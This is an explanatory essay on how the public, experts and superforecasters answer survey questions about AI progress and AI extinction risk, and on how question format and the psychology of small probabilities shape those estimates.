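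The graduates were less pessimistic than superforecasters about autocracy, but more pessimistic than experts. Their median forecast was that 60% of the world's people would live under autocratic governments in 2100, down from about 71% in 2022. Superforecasters expected 65.5% and experts 55%. The graduates were slightly more pessimistic than both groups about American happiness. They expected 80% of Americans to call themselves happy in 2100, compared with 85% for experts and 87% for superforecasters. The public survey didn't collect explanations, so it's unclear why its respondents were pessimistic about extinction.

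### A forecast of other people's answers

Even when all groups read the same words, researchers may later report their answers as if they had been asked a different question. This happened with a prominent result from LEAP's first wave. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

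LEAP had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress, so the answers were forecasts of vote shares rather than those probabilities. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the project, a reader compared the question to an election. Knowing that a forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote doesn't tell you how likely the forecaster thinks Biden is to win.

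Experts with very different beliefs could also give the same answer. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 75% of the panel to call it rapid if it happens and 10% to do so if it doesn't. This expert would answer 23%, the average of the two vote shares weighted by their probabilities. Another expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would also answer 23%.

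The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the paper and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel's votes. It wants to reward accurate forecasts, and it can count the votes in 2030, when people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid. But the question was hard to understand, and some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead.

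The correction matters for the catastrophe estimates because the ninth wave also used slow and rapid scenarios. To combine the experts' 2% and 10% for 2100 into a single risk, you would need to know how likely they think each scenario is. The 28% and 23% aren't probabilities, so they can't be used as weights for the scenarios.

If the public misread a question more often than experts do, part of the gap between their answers would come from the misreading. The institute dropped another question, about the use of AI in schools, because so many people had misinterpreted it.

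### Same words, different effort and rewards

In the first three waves of LEAP, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 minutes and the median member of the public 29 minutes. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. All three groups had to explain their forecasts in writing.

Murphy and colleagues divided LEAP's public into people who had forecast accurately in other studies and people who hadn't. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other. This suggests that the public's lower forecasts of AI progress aren't just the result of people rushing or misunderstanding, since those problems should be worse among the less accurate forecasters.

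LEAP also gives everyone the same background information, including past figures where they exist. This makes the comparison between groups fairer but the public's answers less typical of what people would say without help. Someone who has just read how often Americans use AI at work will forecast it better than someone who hasn't.

LEAP pays prizes for accuracy, and under its scoring rules people can expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. This works when the institute can check the answer within a few years, but not for a catastrophe by 2100, so on the most important questions all three groups have little to gain from careful thought except their own satisfaction.

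The conditions in the XPT were even less equal. Experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts for months, while the graduates only filled in a survey. But the debate changed few minds, so it probably contributed little to the gaps between the groups. The graduates were also more educated than the general public, and education may affect how people handle percentages.

LEAP is the better comparison overall because its public panel is larger, includes people without degrees and gets the same material as the experts. But an engaged panel may think differently from the country as a whole, as the difference from Pew's results suggests.

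### Which gaps recur

The table compares the groups' answers to a selection of identical questions. The figures are medians, except in the two rows that give shares of respondents.

| Question | Survey | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | XPT, 2022 | 2% | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | XPT, 2022 | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | LEAP, 2026 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
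| Share expecting AI to have a positive impact on the US | LEAP, 2026 | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Share expecting people to get worse at forming relationships | LEAP, 2026 | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | LEAP, 2026 | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year when three companies with at most five staff are each worth $10 billion | LEAP, 2025 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |

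The most consistent gap is that the public expects less AI progress than experts do. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the public's median was lower than the experts' in 71% of the forecasts in the first three waves, higher in 21% and statistically indistinguishable in the rest. For example, experts thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public said 12%.

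This gap could explain why the public gave lower answers about both AI's benefits and the smaller disaster. People who think AI will remain fairly limited have less reason to expect it to cure diseases or bring down a power grid. On this view, the public gave lower answers because it expects AI to have less effect, good or bad, and not because it is more relaxed about AI than experts are.

The public and experts sometimes agree about the present but disagree about how fast things will change. In the eighth wave, the groups forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The public said 3 hours, experts 3.4 and superforecasters 3.5. The public's median date for reaching eight hours was 2037, although going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings. During the survey, the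 best measured result rose from 1.5 hours to just over 3.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on a test of very hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts had underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters and the public. So where the public expects less progress than experts do, the experts have usually been more accurate.

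One exception is that the public expected tiny companies to reach enormous valuations slightly sooner than the other groups did. People may have been judging how excitable investors are as much as what AI can do.

### Which gaps reverse

The public gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction caused by AI, but lower ones when the disaster could be much smaller. In the XPT, the public's estimate for extinction was about five times the superforecasters'. In LEAP, which asked about an event that could be as small as a plane crash, the public's estimate was half the superforecasters'.

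Superforecasters distinguish much more sharply between the two outcomes than the public does. They rate the smaller disaster about 180 times as likely as extinction, while the public rates it only about 18 times as likely. These ratios compare different years, deadlines and samples, so the exact figures don't mean much, but a tenfold difference is too large to ignore. Superforecasters may have seen that technologies regularly cause accidents, then reasoned that killing everyone is vastly harder than killing 50 people. A member of the public who only asks whether AI is dangerous could give fairly similar answers for both.

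The gap between superforecasters and experts has also partly reversed. In 2022 superforecasters were far less worried about AI than experts were, and in LEAP's first waves they expected slightly less progress. By the spring of 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than experts did, and gave the smaller disaster a higher probability. Over nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's overall impact about twice as much as experts had. This makes sense if they had underestimated progress the most and were correcting for it. We can't tell from this whether they would now give extinction a probability above 0.38%.

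### Disagreement within each group

Predictions vary much more within each group than between the groups' medians. Murphy and colleagues found that a randomly chosen expert predicts more AI progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. If neither group tended to predict more progress, the figure would be 50%.

Experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030 and the public expected 10%, a gap of 8 points. But a quarter of experts said 9% or less, which is below the public's median, and another quarter said 30% or more. Experts were even more divided on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

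Experts' professions explain hardly any of the differences between their forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* reports 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, of which 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Economists and people at AI companies give much the same range of forecasts in LEAP, even though economists have a reputation for doubting AI and people at AI companies for believing in it.

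Experts are also unsure of their own answers. LEAP asks for a range as well as a middle estimate on many questions, and Murphy and colleagues used these ranges to split the total variation in experts' forecasts into two parts. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51%, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%, which would remain even if all the experts gave the same middle estimate.

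Those figures are for AI progress, but views on extinction are at least as divided. In ESPAI, the middle 90% of researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, while the medians for the XPT's public and AI experts were only one percentage point apart. Superforecasters are the exception when the gap is measured as a ratio, since even the XPT's college graduates gave AI extinction about five times the probability that superforecasters did. Knowing whether someone is an expert or a member of the public therefore doesn't help much in predicting their answer, and a survey that reports only the two medians hides how much people within each group disagree.

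## How much does the way of asking change the number?

In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The institute found a far bigger difference within a single group, its public sample, when it asked the same question in two ways. The group's median probability of AI extinction was 2% the first time and 1 in 30 million the second, a difference of a factor of 600,000.

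### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The first round was an ordinary online survey that asked for percentages. Its results fell neatly between those of the superforecasters and the experts. According to the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, this made Karger wonder at first whether the institute had learned anything from the other two groups.

But Karger also suspected that many people who give a small number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, or even between 5% and 1 in a million. So the institute went back to the same respondents and showed them the known chances of eight to ten other events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their estimates as odds.

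Their median for extinction from any cause also fell, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. A cost-benefit analysis of AI extinction would count 160 million expected deaths using the first round's median and about 270 using the second's.

AI's share of the total extinction risk barely changed. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was two-fifths of the median for extinction from any cause in the first round, and half of it in the second. So people may have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of what probability to give any of them.

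The second set of answers isn't obviously more accurate than the first. A species with a 1 in 15 million chance of dying out every 78 years would last more than a billion years on average, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Humans may be hardier than other mammals, but they also face risks of their own making, such as nuclear war.

A few odd answers can't have caused the drop, because for the median to reach 1 in 30 million, at least half of the respondents had to give that number or a lower one. Even if a fifth had already been that low in the first round, for example by answering 0%, at least another 30% must have lowered their answers.

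Psychologists have found a related effect, in which people judge an outcome to be less likely once they learn the low probability of each separate path to it. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers. In the institute's survey, by contrast, at least half of the sample gave such answers.

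### What the lowest answer means

People who have just read a list of tiny numbers may write a tiny number because of the list. To look into this, the institute removed the lowest reference probabilities in follow-up work. Several respondents then chose the lowest number left. Karger didn't say how many did so or what the new median was.

These respondents may have no feel for small numbers, so that 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million seem much the same to them. Or they may understand the numbers but pick an answer near the bottom of the list to say that AI extinction is very unlikely, much as people tick "strongly disagree" without measuring how strongly they disagree. Karger was not sure how to interpret their answers.

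If people pick the lowest number for AI extinction because they don't understand small numbers, practice with known risks might help them. If they only mean "very unlikely", nobody should use their number to calculate expected deaths. A pollster could find out which explanation is right by first asking people to rank lightning, bee stings and car accidents by likelihood. Someone who ranks them correctly and still picks the lowest number for AI extinction probably means "very unlikely". An extra option such as "less likely than anything on this list" would also help.

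The first round has the same problem, since some of those who answered 2% may also have meant no more than "very unlikely".

### Odds or examples?

Between the rounds, the institute replaced percentages with odds and added reference probabilities, some of them tiny. The results don't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One thought the switch to odds mattered most, because in everyday life people see odds used for long shots such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for things like elections, where the chance is usually between 5% and 95%. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction felt low and a 1 in 1,000 chance felt high, although they are the same. If others react the same way, people who think extinction is possible but extremely unlikely would choose very different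 numbers in the two formats to express the same opinion.

Research on risk communication supports the direction of this argument. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a risk as smaller when it is written as a percentage, such as 5%, than as 1 in 20 people. So a respondent who wants to convey that a risk is small may have to give a lower probability when answering in odds than in percentages. But that research is about how people react to numbers they read, and it would be surprising if the difference in how 5% and 1 in 20 feel could account for a factor of 600,000.

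*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* also recommends expected frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it advises against comparing risks written as "1 in X" with different values of X. A larger X means a smaller risk, which is easy to get backwards. The institute's list required respondents to make this kind of comparison.

Another reader thought the examples mattered more and offered to bet on it. Greenberg's 2017 surveys, described in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, partly fit that view. Their answer list included very low options, which may have been enough to bring one median down to 1 in 10 million without any mention of lightning or presidents. However, the median stayed at 1% when Greenberg repeated the question.

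The reader who favoured the examples as the explanation also suggested how to settle the question. One group would answer in percentages after seeing low reference probabilities, and another would answer in odds after seeing higher ones. Together with the XPT's second round and a fourth group, these would make a two-by-two experiment.

| Answer format | Low reference probabilities | High reference probabilities |
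|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Coin landing tails 50%, dying from lightning 0.0003%, newborn becoming US president 0.00001% | Coin landing tails 50%, die landing on five 17%, dying in a car accident 1% |
| Odds | Coin landing tails 1 in 2, dying from lightning 1 in 300,000, newborn becoming US president 1 in 10 million | Coin landing tails 1 in 2, die landing on five 1 in 6, dying in a car accident 1 in 100 |

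If the odds format causes the tiny estimates, both groups that answer in odds should give them, whichever examples they see. If the low examples cause them, both groups that see those examples should give tiny estimates, including the group that answers in percentages. The two could also reinforce each other, so that only people who answer in odds and see low examples give estimates as low as 1 in 30 million.

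Nobody seems to have run this experiment, although it would need only a short questionnaire. It should use new respondents, because the XPT's respondents had already answered the question once. People who see the same question again, this time next to a list of rare events, may conclude that the researchers thought their first answer was too high.

### Are experts affected too?

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, so the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% might also depend on the format.

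An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had already formed considered views on these risks, so the format probably swayed them less. Superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than the public, so a switch from percentages to odds should confuse them less.

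The critic who had raised the problem agreed, but replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose the switch lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. Both groups' answers would have changed far less than the public's. Yet the superforecasters' median would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. Both would be close to the chance of dying from lightning, and the gap between the two groups would disappear.

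Some evidence supports the employee. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030, given as a percentage, was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. Since they were willing to write several zeros for a risk they thought was tiny, they probably meant their 0.38% for 2100 as a much larger risk. LEAP's experts also went well below 1%, putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow. People who treated 1% as the lowest possible answer could not have produced these medians.

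#### The numbers experts had read

Other people's estimates may also have influenced the experts. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, which gave 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% in their first private forecasts and 3% at the end. Critics suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

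Some experts openly relied on published figures. Karger recalled arguments in which an expert cited estimates from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10. A superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

The list can't be the whole explanation, though, because the superforecasters had the same material and started at 0.5%. They may be better at resisting anchors, or they may have distrusted the people who made the estimates.

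It can also be sensible to start from an earlier estimate. A pandemic specialist who has no time to study AI may do better by relying on other people's conclusions than by guessing. But this makes agreement between surveys weaker evidence that the estimate is right. If some researchers answer 5% because earlier researchers did, a fourth survey that finds 5% adds little evidence to the first.

The fall from 6% to 3% suggests that the AI experts' views were not completely settled. Part of the fall may reflect who stayed in the tournament, since 51% of all the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The public's answers changed much more than the AI experts' did.

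#### Does paying people help?

Rewards for accuracy improve people's forecasts on ordinary questions. In a separate study, Karger and others divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them questions whose answers would soon be known. People in the first group got no reward for accuracy. Those in the second earned more the closer their forecasts were to the truth, and those in the third earned more the closer they were to the forecasts of a set of superforecasters. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

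The third method is reciprocal scoring, which the institute also tried in the XPT. But the XPT's main estimates of extinction risk are beliefs that participants gave without being rewarded for them.

Rewards don't remove the influence of the question's design, however. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that people's stated beliefs depend on a default that the design suggests, even though that default contains no information about the right answer. The effect appeared in laboratory experiments, sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations, and it persisted under payment schemes meant to make honest answers the most profitable. Those settings are very different from forecasting human extinction, but the finding makes it harder to assume that the institute could remove the effect in experts by paying them more.

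### Testing formats on risks with known answers

Researchers can test whether a question format helps people estimate small risks with known rates, though they can't check estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then said that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and the second by a factor of 1.4.

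In this case the reference probability raised the estimate, so examples of rare events don't always lower people's answers. This was only one conversation, and Karger said nobody yet knows whether such examples improve accuracy on average.

Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on how people forecast low and middling probabilities. After a few hundred people had taken part, some formats were drawing more accurate answers than others for low probabilities. Karger didn't name the formats, and warned that the finding might not hold up with more data. Full results don't seem to have come out since, so it is unclear whether people forecast low probabilities more accurately in odds than in percentages.

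Forecasters' ordinary track records don't show whether they can judge tiny probabilities well. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in a million. Someone who says 1% is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but on average scores only about 0.0001 worse than someone who gives the true chance. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 70% scores 0.01 worse on average, a hundred times as much. People can therefore become superforecasters without being able to tell tiny probabilities apart. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which the superforecasting pioneer Philip Tetlock co-wrote, acknowledges that it is unclear how much superforecasting methods can improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

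#### Other formats

A year before the interview, the institute had described several possible tests in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). One would check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and another whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chance. The institute was also trying out new formats, including one in which people would say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning.

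A reader of Morris's post suggested narrowing the answer in steps. Respondents would first say whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, then choose a number within that range. They wouldn't need to know anything about lightning, but the researcher would still have to decide where the ranges stop, and some people might pick the lowest range whatever it was, as they did with the reference probabilities.

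The same reader proposed showing people their answers in another form. For example, someone who gives 1% for extinction from any biological threat and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics would read that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk, and could then change either number. A pollster could do something similar with the public's two answers about AI, by telling people that 2% is 1 in 50 and asking which estimate they stand by. This would cost little and might show whether they meant either answer.

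Another reader wanted the institute to split the extinction question into smaller steps. The XPT asked only about the death of more than 10% of humanity and about a population below 5,000, which would require more than 99.9999% of people to die. Many forecasters may have pictured 99.99% of people dying, which would leave 800,000 alive. The reader expected much lower estimates if forecasters had to work through the intermediate losses. Lower estimates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, though, because the experiments reanalysed by Ingendahl and colleagues suggest that listing low probabilities can in itself lower the final answer.

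Some formats that work for common events work poorly for rare ones. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes the difficulties medical experts had estimating probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. When they marked several probabilities on a single line from 0 to 1, they tended to space the marks to look attractive. They also found it hard or impossible to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. A third method asked them to compare a bet on the event with a bet on a known chance, but the situations were often too rare or too unethical to imagine. Extinction would be at least as hard to picture a hundred times, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it will happen.

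#### Which way do the errors go?

These problems also matter for policy, because some advocates of precaution argue, as Morris explains, that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as the larger one. The reader who proposed the stepwise format answered that people are much more likely to write 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% than the reverse, because they so rarely think about anything that improbable. The XPT's second round makes this less certain, since half of the public participants gave estimates of 0.0000033% or lower after seeing a few examples of that size.

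#### Which events to compare with extinction

Even if Atanasov's project finds the best format for questions about bee stings, that format may not be the best one for AI. When Rodriguez raised this with Karger, Karger said that most people are as unsure about deaths from lightning, before looking them up, as they are about AI, but that lightning has a known yearly death rate, unlike AI extinction. Karger suggested working up to AI through intermediate questions, such as how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now. The present rate is still relevant to that question, but technology may have changed it by then.

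The choice of examples is harder to get right. Lightning deaths, bee stings and presidencies rarely happen to any one person. A list of disasters that struck much of the world would probably lead people to give higher estimates, since two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic all happened within about 30 years. To choose a list, a researcher has to decide which kind of event AI extinction resembles, which is a large part of what respondents are supposed to be judging.

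## Why are small probabilities hard to judge?

Psychologists measured how badly people judge rare dangers decades before the first surveys on AI. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people in Oregon how often Americans died from 41 causes, from smallpox to heart disease. The researchers could check the answers against official death statistics, which nobody can do for estimates of AI extinction risk.

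### Rare deaths and common ones

In one of their experiments, 40 students read that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and 34 others read that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups then estimated the yearly deaths from the other 40 causes. The estimates in the table are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by students given the car figure | Estimate by students given the electrocution figure |
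|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The students overestimated deaths from most of the rare causes and greatly underestimated deaths from the common ones. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's answers implied only 68 times as many, and the second group's 244 times as many.

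Students who had read the larger reference figure also gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, and more than four times as high for botulism. Yet the two groups' estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, so they largely agreed on which causes were more common, even though they had a poor sense of how common each one was. Similarly, the XPT's public sample barely changed its estimate of AI's share of the extinction risk, while its estimate of the risk itself fell sharply.

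Smallpox is the closest case to AI extinction, because no American had died of it since 1949. The students still estimated dozens of deaths a year. Some probably didn't know the disease had disappeared from the country, but people evidently don't answer zero just because something isn't happening.

Difficulty with large numbers can't explain all of this. Lichtenstein and colleagues had other students compare pairs of words, such as "the" and "cork", and estimate how many times as often one appears in print as the other. The true ratio for that pair is about 6,000. The estimated ratios for words averaged about twice the true ones, but rose in step with them. For causes of death, people underestimated ratios above about 50 to 1, and by more as the ratios grew. Everyone sees thousands of words a day, whereas most people personally know of only a few deaths. If experience explains the difference,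 judgments of AI extinction should be among the worst, since nobody has experience of it.

### Vivid cases

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. To see whether it could explain the errors, Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of a local newspaper from 1975. Homicide killed 23% fewer Americans than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide. Students also tended to give higher estimates for causes that appeared often in the news than for other causes of similar frequency. Warning people about these sources of error didn't enable them to correct their answers.

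This became one of the best-known findings about risk, but part of it has not been consistently replicated. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original data together with replications from Germany and Switzerland. The media in all three countries reported dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes and murder, far more than less dramatic ones, such as those from diabetes. But people clearly overestimated the dramatic ones more only in the original study. Pachur's analysis suggests that people judge by deaths among their own acquaintances and largely disregard what they have seen in the news. Pachur compared the causes' ranks, so the result doesn't affect the broader finding that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

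People have seen many films and headlines about AI extinction, but none of them knows anyone who died from it. If they discount the films, as Pachur's results suggest they would, they have hardly any examples to judge from. Availability could then push estimates up or down. Someone who can easily picture a machine uprising may answer 30%, while someone who can't imagine how software would kill anyone may answer zero for equally poor reasons.

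### Adding scenarios

Scenarios can partly substitute for examples when people judge probabilities. Tversky and Koehler (1994) argued in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event. But listing kinds of accident, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, brings more deaths to mind, so people tend to judge the longer description more probable.

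In their theory, every description of an event has some support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability is the support for the event divided by the total support for the event and its alternative. If AI causing extinction has a support of 1 for someone, and AI not causing it has 99, that person judges the probability that AI causes extinction to be 1 out of 100, or 1%.

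Now suppose the question asks about extinction from an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war started by an AI, a collapse of food and power supplies, or any other cause, and that this raises the support for extinction from 1 to 3. The answer becomes 3 out of 102, or 2.9%. If the question had instead listed ways to survive, such as nobody building a dangerous system, people keeping control of it, or a few communities holding out on remote islands, the support for survival might have tripled from 99 to 297. The answer would then be 1 out of 298, or 0.3%.

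These numbers are invented, but they span about the same range as the XPT's medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Specialists in AI risk spend their careers spelling out how things could go wrong, while superforecasters have more practice at thinking of reasons why a dramatic change won't happen. Two people could therefore have the same evidence and still differ by a factor of eight because each has thought in more detail about a different outcome. Researchers could ask both groups to list routes to extinction and routes to survival before they answer, to see if the gap shrinks.

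Unpacking may be why the researchers ESPAI surveyed gave a higher median probability of catastrophe from losing control of AI than from AI advances in general. But in the experiments that Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed, scenarios lowered estimates when each came with a low probability. Vivid scenarios without numbers could therefore have the opposite effect to dull ones with low probabilities attached.

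Tversky and Koehler also found that unpacking matters less when people judge frequencies than when they judge the probability of a single case. A pollster could ask on how many of 1,000 planets like ours AI would kill everyone. That might reduce the effect, if respondents can imagine such a set of planets.

### Denominators and arithmetic

People may also focus on the top number of a fraction and neglect the bottom one, which psychologists call denominator neglect. In one experiment, participants could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from either a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a large bowl with fewer than 10 red beans in 100. Many chose the large bowl, and some said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

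When a survey asks for the risk of extinction as "1 in X", the numerator is fixed, so the answer depends entirely on the denominator, which people tend to neglect. Someone who neglects it may treat 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million as the same very small chance, and could give an answer a thousand times too high or too low without noticing.

Some people can't convert between odds such as 1 in 1,000 and percentages. One question on a standard test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and chances, is what percentage of tickets win a car if the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000. The share who correctly answer 0.1% has ranged from about a fifth in one sample to nearly three-quarters in another. People who get this wrong can't reliably express a belief of 1 in 1,000 as a percentage, even if they have thought carefully about AI.

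Numeracy doesn't seem to explain the differences between good forecasters, though. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) analysed 764,448 forecasts by 1,718 people, on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. When they rounded the forecasts to coarser scales, such as the handful of categories that intelligence analysts use, the forecasts became less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained real information. Forecasters with more skill, effort, experience and training lost the most accuracy from rounding, while numeracy and education mattered much less.

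This is encouraging, because people can acquire skill and training. Randomly chosen groups of these forecasters had taken a one-hour online course that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events have happened. But everybody in the study had at least a bachelor's degree, so few would have struggled with the lottery question. Friedman and colleagues also found that the value of precision didn't depend on extreme forecasts, so their results don't show that training helps with tiny probabilities.

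### Shrinkage towards the middle

The students' errors with botulism and heart disease could both come from one process. When people are unsure of a proportion, they may shift their estimate part of the way towards some typical value, which raises low estimates and lowers high ones.

*Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) gives an everyday reason for making estimates less extreme than what we have seen. If the first three trees you see of a new species are enormous, you should probably guess that the species is tall, but not as tall as those three, since they may be unusual. Likewise, someone who has met almost no Cambodian Americans can reasonably suppose there are more of them than personal experience suggests.

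The formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in the strict sense, in which 10% is 1 to 9. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. Landy and colleagues drew on work from 2012 by Zhang and Maloney, who had proposed that people's estimates form a straight line when both the true and the judged proportions are in log-odds:

stated log-odds = g × believed log-odds + (1 − g) × log-odds of the default

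The default is the typical value that people move towards, and g is the weight they give to their own belief, from 0 if they state only the default to 1 if they state only what they believe. If g is 0.5 and the default is 50%, the formula takes the square root of the odds. A belief of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 1 to 3, which is 25%.

| What the person believes | What they state if the default is 50% | What they state if the default is 1% |
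|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% |

These values of g and the default are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for AI extinction. But they show that a person who answers 3% could believe the risk is either 1 in 1,000 or 10%, depending on the default. The bottom rows of the last column also show that shrinkage can make people understate a risk.

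#### Evidence from population surveys

Landy and colleagues tested the formula on two large surveys in which people guessed what share of their country's population were immigrants, Muslims, over 65 and so on. In a poll of 11,527 people in 14 countries, average guesses were too high for small groups and too low for large ones in 95 of 98 cases. The guesses typically differed from the true share by 17 percentage points, but by only 6 from what the formula predicts a person who knows the true share would guess.

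They also found that most countries' guesses of their immigrant share were a little lower than shrinkage alone would predict for a group of that size, even though every country in the poll overestimated the share, sometimes by a factor of eight. Commentators had blamed the overestimates on fear or the media.

*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. The formula explained people's errors far better than their attitudes to particular groups did. People made the same errors about things nobody has strong feelings about, such as how many Americans own a washing machine. The shrinkage can be severe. In a 2022 YouGov survey, Americans put the size of a group that makes up 0.6% of adults at 21%. With a default of 50%, g would have to be as low as about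 0.26 to produce that estimate. YouGov noted that respondents didn't have to make their estimates for different groups add up to 100%, a requirement that would have lowered some of them.

Shrinkage doesn't fully explain people's estimates, even for population groups. In experiments described in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026), participants who saw sets of faces that were 45% Black estimated the share at more than 50%. Shrinkage towards a default of 50% or less can't push an estimate past 50%. People also overestimated a 25% share of Black faces by more than a 25% share of white faces. Kardosh and Sklar think that unusual things also stand out in perception and memory, so people overestimate them before they try to produce a number. They accept that both processes probably contribute.

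#### Uncertainty and noise

People are likely to pull their answers further toward the middle when they are less sure of them. The economics paper *Cognitive uncertainty* treats this as a general feature of hard problems. On this view, answering "50" to mean "I don't know" is the extreme case, where g is zero.

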